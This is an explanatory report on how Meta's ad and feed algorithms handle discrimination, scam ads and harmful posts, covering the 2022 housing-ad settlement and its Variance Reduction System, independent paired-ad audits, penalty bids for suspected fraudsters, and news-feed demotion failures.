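Outsiders can't see Meta's bids or predictions, but anyone can buy ads and see who receives them. In a paired-ad audit, researchers run two different ads at the same time with the same budget and target audience. Both ads face the same users and competition, so if one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the platform's delivery algorithms caused the difference. Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first such audits of Facebook. *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that delivery was skewed by gender and race even though the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

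Race is harder to measure than gender because Meta tells advertisers the age, gender and media market of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Auditors therefore use North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They upload a list containing only Black voters from some of the state's media markets and only White voters from the others, so the market where an ad appeared indicates the viewer's race. Some audits repeat the test with the markets swapped to check that location isn't causing any racial difference in delivery.

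Later paired-ad audits by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found skewed delivery of job ads in 2021 and education ads in 2024. The researchers argue that this skew may break anti-discrimination law.

An earlier remedy restricted how advertisers could target housing ads. When Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, in 2019, it removed targeting options related to protected groups from these ads and modified its Lookalike Audience tool, which finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. In a 2022 audit, Sapiezynski and colleagues reported that the modified tool, renamed Special Ad Audience, still produced demographically biased audiences.

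### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered targeting options, the Lookalike tool and the algorithms that decide which members of a targeted audience see an ad. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum at the time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case.

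Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which brings the audience an ad actually gets closer to the audience it could have had. The system compares two quantities for each group:

**eligible ratio = group's impressions of any ad ÷ all impressions of any ad, among targeted users over the past 30 days**

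**delivery ratio = group's impressions of this ad ÷ all impressions of this ad**

The eligible ratio counts impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person, so it gives heavy users more weight. Suppose an ad targets 100 men who each saw 100 ads last month and 100 women who each saw 300. The men received 10,000 impressions and the women 30,000, so the target for the new ad is 25% men and 75% women. This avoids treating differences in how much people use Facebook as bias in one ad's delivery. But it also makes past delivery the standard of fairness. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that the goal should not depend on earlier delivery.

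The settlement's measure of unfairness is the distance between the two sets of ratios:

**variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another to hit the target, not the usual statistical measure. If the landlord's target is half men and half women, an audience that is 60% male has a variance of 10%. The multiplier of 1.3 reduces that to about 3.6%.

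Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, sorting people into African American, Hispanic, White and other. The agreement doesn't require every ad to meet the target. It sets a minimum coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance must fall below a threshold. A January 2023 letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) raised the requirement in stages:

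| Requirement | Over 1,000 impressions, by April 2023 | Over 1,000 impressions, by December 2023 | At least 300 impressions, by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

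Even at the final level, almost one in five of the larger ads could exceed 10% variance by race without putting Meta in breach.

### A correction that watches the output

Once a housing ad is running, the system periodically counts its impressions by group, adds random noise to protect privacy and calculates the variance. A machine-learning module then decides whether to raise or lower the advertiser's bid for a particular viewer. The module doesn't receive the viewer's race or gender. It works from a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, and Meta trained it on past data to predict which adjustment will bring the ad closer to its target. (Meta also changes bids to penalise advertisers it suspects of fraud.)

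This approach has an advantage over correcting each model separately, as Wang and colleagues did at Google. If another team retrains the click model, or a rival starts bidding more for women, the delivery ratio changes and the system can respond, without anyone having to predict how the components will interact. But it can correct only the disparities it measures, in the ads it covers.

Most advertisers set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta doesn't report the individual bids, the multipliers or their effect on costs.

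### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system by comparing delivery of the same ad with and without it. Meta may reject undeclared housing ads and the advertiser's future ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They declared only one copy of each as a housing ad, which Meta's public statements implied would turn the system on.

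Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. There were 36 pairs, one for each combination of six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences. Unlike in earlier paired-ad audits, the two copies went to separate random audiences, because identical ads would have competed with each other for the same audience, so the copies may have faced slightly different competing ads.

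In all 18 race experiments, race variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender experiments without the system.

The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios for their audiences, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads with the system turned on. This favours the system, because those ads were bound to look fairly close to a target calculated from their own results. But a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the people whose uploaded names Meta had matched to real accounts were Black, close to the estimated target of 42%.

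The change in the raw numbers is also too large for the estimate to explain. The team expected the hair-product ad to reach mostly Black women. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions without the system, and 43–44% in all three runs with the system on.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the same hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result without the system. Variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad and three audiences, too few to establish how the system treated job and credit ads in general, but it shows that a safeguard with the same name can be much weaker without a set target.

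### Fewer people for the same money

On average, turning the system on reduced the number of different people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are largely the same effect, because each copy of the ad had the same $20 budget. Reaching 902 people instead of 1,000 on the same budget costs about 11% more per person.

The lost reach matters because variance can fall without anyone gaining. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, and the target is equal numbers. The platform can bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to 200 more women or to 200 fewer men. The second option is called levelling down, because it achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off. In the auction example, a multiplier of 0.8 on bids for men would cut the value of the landlord's ad from 0.06 to 0.048. The ad would then lose to the rival at 0.05 and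 reach nobody.

Imana and colleagues found that in four of the six experiments with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't gain a corresponding amount. Missing a hair-product ad does little harm, but the settlement did nothing to prevent the same outcome for apartment ads. The researchers recommend requiring that the total number of impressions not fall.

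### Meeting the target without widening access

The settlement measures delivery by counting impressions rather than the people who saw the ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an algorithm shows an apartment ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each gender receives half the impressions, so with an equal target the variance is zero, even though only one woman learns about the apartment. Counting the distinct people reached in each group would reveal the disparity.

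The coverage rule has a similar weakness because it counts an ad with 1,000 impressions as much as an ad with a million. The researchers examined nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, with about 1.3 billion impressions in total. They used political ads because Meta publishes data on them, and assumed that housing and job ads vary in size similarly. Under the 81% target for race, Meta could leave 19% of ads uncorrected. Those ads would account for about 19% of impressions if Meta picked them at random, but 79% if it picked the largest. There is no evidence that Meta picked the largest ads, but it could have done so and still passed every review.

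The system also checks race and gender separately. If the target for each is half and half, an ad shown only to White women and Black men, in equal numbers, has zero variance on both, even though no Black women or White men see it. Ebadolahi writes that the system doesn't protect against discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, or on other characteristics such as disability and national origin. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a gender check similarly missed the unequal treatment of new mothers.

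### Splitting the budget

A simpler method did better. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that had Meta's system turned on. They again ran 36 experiments, and in the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

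Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach than others. The comparison was also with Meta's system rather than ordinary delivery, so it doesn't show that ads can be delivered fairly without losing reach. It does suggest that much of the lost reach came from how Meta designed its correction.

A landlord couldn't use this method alone, because it requires knowing each user's race and gender, and Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by either. Meta would have to split the budget itself, using the race estimates it already makes for the current system. Imana and colleagues argue that this would be fairly easy, since Meta already offers advertisers tools that divide their budgets automatically. They don't present the method as a finished solution, and splitting a budget across many combinations of characteristics would leave little money for each.

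### Meta's case and what the reviewer checked

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the system as a way to distribute ads more equitably, and cites an independent reviewer's finding that it met the agreed standards. Meta also applied it to job and credit ads, although the settlement covered only housing. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that the settlement showed that removing algorithmic bias had "never been a question of feasibility" and was "a question of will".

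The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and that the Justice Department had to approve. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage for each reporting period from aggregated data that Meta supplied, and its coverage figures differed from Meta's by zero percent. Because the data came from Meta, the match confirms Meta's arithmetic more than it confirms who saw the ads. Guidehouse also used synthetic data to study how much sampling, privacy noise and the method of estimating race affected the results, but it ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

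The agreement allowed the reviewer to ask Meta for more information only if it was necessary to verify the coverage targets. If Meta refused, the reviewer could involve the government and eventually the court. The targets didn't include reach or price, so even a thorough reviewer could have missed the 9.8% fall in reach.

The best evidence for Meta's system comes from a critical study by Imana and colleagues. They bought their own ads, used none of Meta's internal data, and found that the system greatly reduced racial skew in the delivery of ads declared as housing. They object to the choice of target and the drawbacks of meeting it.

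### After June 2026

Meta's obligation to run the system and the court's power to enforce it lasted only for the settlement's term, which ended on June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, lists no filings after January 2023, and no extension seems to have become public since. So the agreement has very probably lapsed.

Public information about the system had become scarce well before that. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from October 2024. The settlement's schedule called for about five more.

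Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it still runs the system. As of late November 2026, its advertiser policy, *Discriminatory Practices*, doesn't mention the system but still requires US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads as a special category. That declaration turned the system on in the 2025 experiments, so the system may still be running. But the declaration also limits how advertisers can target their ads, so Meta would have a reason to keep the requirement even if it had switched the system off.

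Meta has some reason to continue, because the government's promise not to sue it under the Fair Housing Act over the same allegations ended along with Meta's obligations.

An outside team could check whether the correction still works by repeating the paired experiment, which originally used 72 ads with a combined budget of $1,440. If ads declared as housing now show the same racial skew as undeclared copies, Meta has probably turned the correction off or weakened it.

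## Meta's scam ads: a fraud detector feeding an auction

Meta also uses bid adjustments against fraud. Automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a scammer. Meta bans those it is almost certain about and charges other suspects more for ads. Reuters described this in November 2025, based on internal documents written since 2021, and The Pulitzer Prizes have republished the article and others from the same investigation. Outsiders know the documents mainly through Reuters' summaries and short quotations, but these give a rare view of how a harm detector connects to the rest of a ranking stack.

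### From a fraud score to a price

Before the bidding, Meta's systems calculate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if that probability is 95% or higher. Likely scammers below that threshold can keep advertising but must pay more to win an auction, under a policy that Meta introduced in 2024 and calls "penalty bids". The auction then scores their ads as usual, partly on how likely each viewer is to respond. That prediction draws on the viewer's past behaviour, so people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

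| Step | What Reuters reported from the documents | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Systems calculate the odds of fraud before the bidding | How often they are wrong |
| Ban | Only at 95% certainty or more | Why Meta chose 95% |
| Penalty bid | Likely scammers below 95% pay more to win | How much more, and at what score it starts |
| Personalisation | People who click on scam ads are likely to see more | How many more |

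In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta kept the account and charged it more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the advertiser, but didn't say when.

Reuters reported these steps separately and gave no measurement of how the penalty and personalisation combine. The idea that one can outweigh the other is an inference from the auction formula.

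### A penalty and a previous click

Suppose a scam advertiser bids $2 per click and its ad has a quality score of zero. For a new viewer with a predicted click rate of 2%, the ad is worth 0.04 in the auction, and a penalty that halves the effective bid reduces this to 0.02. Another viewer has clicked on a similar ad before, so the model predicts a click rate of 6%, and the ad is worth 0.06 even with the penalty. That is 1.5 times its unpenalised value for the new viewer. If the best rival ad is worth 0.05 in both auctions, the penalty doesn't change either result, because the scam ad would lose the new viewer anyway and still wins the one who clicked before.

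These numbers are invented, and the real penalty sizes are not public. In general, a previous click outweighs a penalty that halves the bid whenever it more than doubles the predicted response. To outweigh a 90% penalty, the click would have to increase the predicted response more than tenfold.

The penalty still helps, because without it the ad would be worth 0.12 for the previous clicker and would beat more rivals. But people who have already responded to a scam remain the most exposed.

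The penalty may also favour the most profitable scams. The advertiser would normally have to bid about $0.83 to beat the rival for the previous clicker, but the penalty raises that to about $1.67. That is too much for a scam that makes $1 per click, but not for one that makes $10. According to the documents, Meta expected to sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue.

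### Fifteen billion ads a day

Meta estimated in an internal document from December 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. In another internal document from late 2024, it estimated annual revenue from this category at about $7 billion. Santa Clara County, California, is suing Meta over scam ads, and its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) puts the number of people who use Meta's apps each day at 3.56 billion. The average is therefore about four such ads per person per day, though personalisation probably makes the distribution very uneven.

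A larger figure of about $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue, was a projection that also covered banned goods and services such as illegal casinos.

The documents also describe a limit on enforcement in the first half of 2025. Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included revenue from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", so the limit was less than 4% of that revenue. The team could have removed more than 4% of these ads, however, if Meta counted only its net loss, because when an auction excludes one ad, another advertiser usually pays something for the slot.

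Meta also planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. Santa Clara County objects that Meta could meet such a target by increasing its other revenue. Meta's total revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024 and about $201 billion in 2025, so meeting the target would have cut the share by 28% but revenue from these ads by only 12%, from about $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

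### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found that the true figure was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on safety, including work against scams, and had gone ahead with that spending.

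Stone also disputed that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. He described the 0.15% figure as part of a revenue projection, not a hard limit. He said penalty bids were meant to reduce scam advertising by making suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after their introduction showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Stone acknowledged layoffs but said Meta had substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads. In a longer statement to the newsletter Platformer, quoted in *Meta has a scam problem*, the company objected that the documents covered its efforts to measure the problem but left out much of what it had done about it.

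The slight fall in revenue suggests that penalty bids were not simply a way to make more money from scammers. The 58% fall in reports is the best available evidence that users saw fewer scam ads, but Platformer questions how much it means when Meta had been failing to act on so many valid reports. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports a week. Those reports were about scammers who messaged users, not scam ads, but people who get no response may stop reporting either.

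Reports could also fall faster than losses if personalisation steers scam ads away from people who recognise them and towards people who don't. Reuters didn't report how Meta tested the penalties, and some test designs would overstate their effect. Suppose Meta penalised scammers in auctions for half of its users, and the scammers shifted spending to the other half. The first half would then see fewer scam ads than the second, even if the total hadn't changed.

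### An accurate detector and the ads that still run

Suppose the detector is perfectly calibrated and gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. About 900 of them are scammers, so a calibration test would show no error, but Meta bans none of them because 90% is below the threshold.

A detector can also rank every scammer above every honest advertiser and still ban nobody. For example, one version might score every scammer at 97% and another might score them all at 90%, while both score honest advertisers at 10%. Both versions separate the two groups equally well, but the first bans every scammer and the second bans none. A better detector could therefore help a great deal by making Meta more certain about the scammers it already suspects. How much it helps depends on the threshold and on how much revenue the company is willing to lose.

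Choosing a threshold requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. If the only choice were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as keeping a scammer. Penalty bids complicate the calculation by adding a third option. With or without them, testing the detector can't show whether 19 to 1 is the right ratio.

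Other rules affected what happened to ads after Meta's systems flagged them. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud seven times without being blocked, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. Ads bought through Meta's main Chinese agencies stayed up until a human reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system by running ads through accounts linked to such agencies. The ads, which asked people whether they wanted a 10% return every week, reached more than 20,000 people. He had also confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads immediately when they weren't bought through an agency.

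Meta's record in China suggests that enforcement choices mattered a great deal. Meta set up a dedicated anti-fraud team, and in the second half of 2024 the share of its Chinese ad revenue coming from scams and other banned content fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone responded that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Several things changed at once, so the team's effect can't be isolated, but Meta had shown that it could halve the share within months.

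A block that works in one country can also move ads to another. Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify the identity of advertisers, and Meta's tests showed that this immediately reduced scam ads there by as much as 29%. But many scammers target several countries at once, so measuring only Taiwan would show the reduction and miss the ads that moved elsewhere. If an ad would appear 100 times in each of three countries and one of them blocks it, the delivery system can show it 150 times in each of the other two. In a document from March 2025, Meta staff noted that revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move too.

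### Lawsuits and outside counts in 2026

The investigation led to several lawsuits. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, asking for penalties and Meta's improper profits, according to the Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, according to Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). Rhode Island wants the court to appoint a monitor.

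These suits add little independent evidence about how the detector and auction work together. Santa Clara County's complaint relies on public documents and its lawyers' investigation, and its account of penalty bids comes from Reuters. The county makes one new claim, that Meta can adjust the number of illicit ads people see to meet revenue targets, for example by raising the 95% threshold. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved.

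The complaint also argues that the auction's quality score doesn't solve the problem. A positive score helps a scam ad win. If the score is zero or negative, the county argues, Meta has effectively identified the ad as a scam and is still willing to sell it space. The second claim is weak, because an honest ad can also get a low score for being irrelevant or annoying. The first is more convincing, since a polished scam that suits its audience might score well even if the quality model works as intended.

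*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, alleges that Meta knowingly used people's data to help advertisers target vulnerable users. The documents Reuters described in November 2025 support the narrower claim that the ordinary personalisation system tends to show more scam ads to people who click on them. This can happen without anyone choosing to target vulnerable people.

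*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the suit "unfounded". Stone said the state had refused to discuss Meta's protections and ignored the full range of its work. He cited the removal of more than 159 million scam ads, expanded advertiser verification and new warnings for users. We can't compare the removals directly with the 15 billion ads a day, because one removed ad might have appeared millions of times or never. A rise in removals could also mean that scammers are submitting more ads.

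Meta has done better in some private lawsuits. A federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment-scam ads because federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The ruling didn't depend on how well Meta polices fraud. In another case, Meta argued that its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

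MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026) reports that a study for Austria's regulator found more than 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads on Facebook and Instagram within three months. The study called scam advertising there a systemic risk under EU law. European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026. The platforms took down only 27% of them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*, which gives no separate figure for Meta. These counts show that many scam ads still reach the platforms, but they don't show whether the detector missed them or Meta's other rules let them run.

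Answering that would require the detector's scores for the ads that ran, and the penalties and predicted responses in each auction. Meta doesn't appear to have published any of these, or confirmed whether the threshold is still 95%. If the suits by Santa Clara County or Rhode Island reach discovery, Meta may have to hand over such records.

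## Facebook's news feed: harmful posts detected but still promoted

Many scam ads kept running because Meta banned an advertiser only when it was almost certain of fraud. Facebook's news feed systems did mark harmful posts for demotion, but some still reached large audiences. In 2019 a data scientist found that some posts scored too high for a demotion to matter, and from October 2021 a bug kept demotions from working properly for months. The evidence comes from leaked documents and company statements and covers misinformation and violent content, not fairness.

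### Points for comments and reshares

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which he said was worse for people's well-being. Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

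Facebook scored "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

If the ranking score used these weights, a family photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment would score 0.5. An argumentative post with chances of 5% and 4% would score 1.25 and rank above it.

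The new algorithm also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of resharing the argumentative post, and a reshare would lead to four significant comments by other people. Those comments are together worth 120 points, so the term adds 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 points. This is nearly twice the post's original score, so the post's ranking for this user now depends mostly on how other people are expected to respond to it.

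### What staff found

The change achieved some of its goals. Time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy. But many users said in surveys that summer that their feeds had got worse, and researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

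Publishers and politicians adapted to the new score. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80%. Tests on old posts would miss this kind of drift, because the ranking formula was changing what people posted.

Andy Stone, speaking for Facebook, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which was why Facebook had an integrity team. Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) had already defended the change, citing research that people have more meaningful conversations with people they know, and listing the company's efforts to reduce clickbait and misleading posts.

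Some evidence supports the company. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that when Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the share of their views that went to untrustworthy content rose by 70%. The ordinary feed was therefore better in this respect. But its ranking included terms for quality as well as engagement, so the experiment doesn't show that the engagement terms were harmless.

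### Removing the term for some topics

Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if it came with "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In 2021 Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

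A fix limited to certain topics depends on the classifier that identifies those topics. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, proposes a test that removes the downstream term from all posts in most of the countries that Facebook considered at high risk, because the civic classifier had low coverage in many of them. If a classifier recognises only 30% of a country's civic posts, the other 70% keep their boost, even though the fix works as designed on every post it reaches. The plan also covers other measures that don't require a model to judge what a post is about: slowing down posts that are spreading quickly and demoting posts that have passed through two or more reshares.

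Facebook also removed a smaller term from the score. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change.

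That outcome is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. A 2020 document counted 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at four points each, the weight Facebook had used since 2018, they added up to less than 3% of the points from likes. But they were concentrated on the worst posts, so Facebook could stop counting them with little loss of engagement. However, Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, so the improvement may not all be due to the change in how it weighted angry reactions.

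### Half of a billion

Facebook had also been demoting harmful posts directly, often by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred. A harmful post with a score of 400 would drop to 200, and most users would never scroll far enough to see it.

In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving such a score leaves 500 million, so the post stays at the top of the feed. Facebook would have had to divide the original billion by 2.5 million to lower the score to 400. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

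The classifier could have been right about every one of these posts, and the code that halved the scores could have passed its test. The failure came from the size of the engagement score, which neither component's test would have covered. The demotion was also weakest on posts with the highest scores, which may have needed it most. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 in which posts with very high reach were more likely than average to be rated "bad for the world" by users.

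Capping scores or lowering weights would have helped. Facebook had been promoting live video with a weight as high as 600, which, according to an internal document, caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped that weight at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

### Five months without a cause

The second failure was a bug. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes an internal report in which engineers called it a "massive ranking failure".

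| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Facebook introduces the bug, with no noticeable effect |
| October 2021 | Engineers notice a surge of misinformation in the feed |
| Following weeks | The surge subsides, then flares up repeatedly |
| March 11, 2022 | Engineers fix the problem |
| March 31, 2022 | The Verge publishes its article |

Outside fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly shared misinformation. The feed should have suppressed these posts but distributed them instead, and the accounts' views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Facebook's systems also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all news feed views to potential "integrity risks".

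Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its scale. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. The bug didn't affect posts that qualified for deletion. In another statement, quoted in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta said the bug had affected only "a very small number of views", because the great majority of posts are never eligible for demotion. It added that fact-checking labels, removals and other demotions had kept working.

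The engineers' estimate and Meta's statement can both be true. Suppose the faulty code handled half of all views, and one view in 1,000 was of a post due for demotion. Half of all views would then be at risk, but the bug could affect only one in 2,000. If each of the nearly three billion people who used Facebook at the time saw 100 posts a day, that tiny share would still come to about 150 million views a day.

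The 30% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how strong the demotion normally was. If demotion removes a fraction *d* of a post's views, a complete failure of demotion raises views by *d*/(1 − *d*). The table shows how often demotion would have to fail to produce a 30% rise, assuming the bug did nothing else.

| Normal cut in views | Rise if demotion fails completely | Failure rate that gives a 30% rise |
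|---|---|---|
| 23% | 30% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 900% | 3.3% |

So the bug may have disabled a weak demotion entirely or a strong one occasionally. The second possibility would fit Osborne's description of "inconsistencies". In either case, losing the demotion is enough to explain a 30% rise without the bug actively promoting anything, although some headlines described the posts as boosted.

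Meta never explained publicly what the bug was, why it lay dormant for two years or why its effects came and went. It also didn't say which posts benefited or how many extra views they received. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, points out that Osborne gave no data to support his claim that the impact was small. The cause could have been a hidden dependency between teams' models, of the kind Sculley and colleagues warned about, or an ordinary coding error.

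### Counting views of flagged posts

A classifier can pass every test while its output has no effect on the feed, so testing it more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed either failure. Checking that each flagged post's score had fallen might have caught the 2021 bug, but it would have missed the other failure, because those posts' enormous scores did fall by half. It is better to monitor how often users see flagged posts.

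The overall rate of harmful views is too coarse to detect this. If flagged posts make up 0.1% of views, a 30% rise brings them to 0.13%, which could easily look like normal variation. The published figures are even harder to use because, as Protocol notes, a rise in violent content in early 2022 could have come from the bug or from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Even a direct count of flagged views can mislead. It rises when demotion fails, but also when people post more misinformation or when a better classifier flags more of it. One way to separate these causes is to switch demotion off for a small random group of users and compare them with everyone else:

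**demotion effect = 1 − (flagged views per user with demotion ÷ flagged views per user without it)**

Suppose ordinary users see 5 flagged posts a month and a comparison group without demotion sees 10, so demotion halves exposure. If misinformation doubles, the numbers become 10 and 20, and demotion still cuts exposure by 50%. If instead a bug disables demotion, both groups see 10 and the effect drops to zero.

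Facebook ran a similar experiment, according to Merrill and Oremus. It turned off safety measures for a subset of users, who then saw more misinformation and more "sexual/shocking" content. In such experiments, a company knowingly shows some people more harmful material. Turning the measures off for a small group and a short time limits the harm, but it also makes small effects harder to detect.

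Companies also need to choose carefully what else they measure in these groups. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A team that judged demotion by one month of engagement would have concluded that it was bad for business.

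Counting views of flagged posts misses harmful posts that the classifier didn't flag, so a platform also needs people to review a random sample of what users see. The count doesn't show where a fault is, either. Facebook's engineers noticed the surge in October 2021 but didn't find the cause until March 2022. To narrow the search, they would have needed a record of each flagged post's score and position before and after every step in the ranking stack.

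### Demotion since January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections. It also said it would drop most demotions of posts that its systems merely predicted might break the rules. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, so this time Meta deliberately disconnected its classifiers from the ranking. Its own analyses had found that these classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

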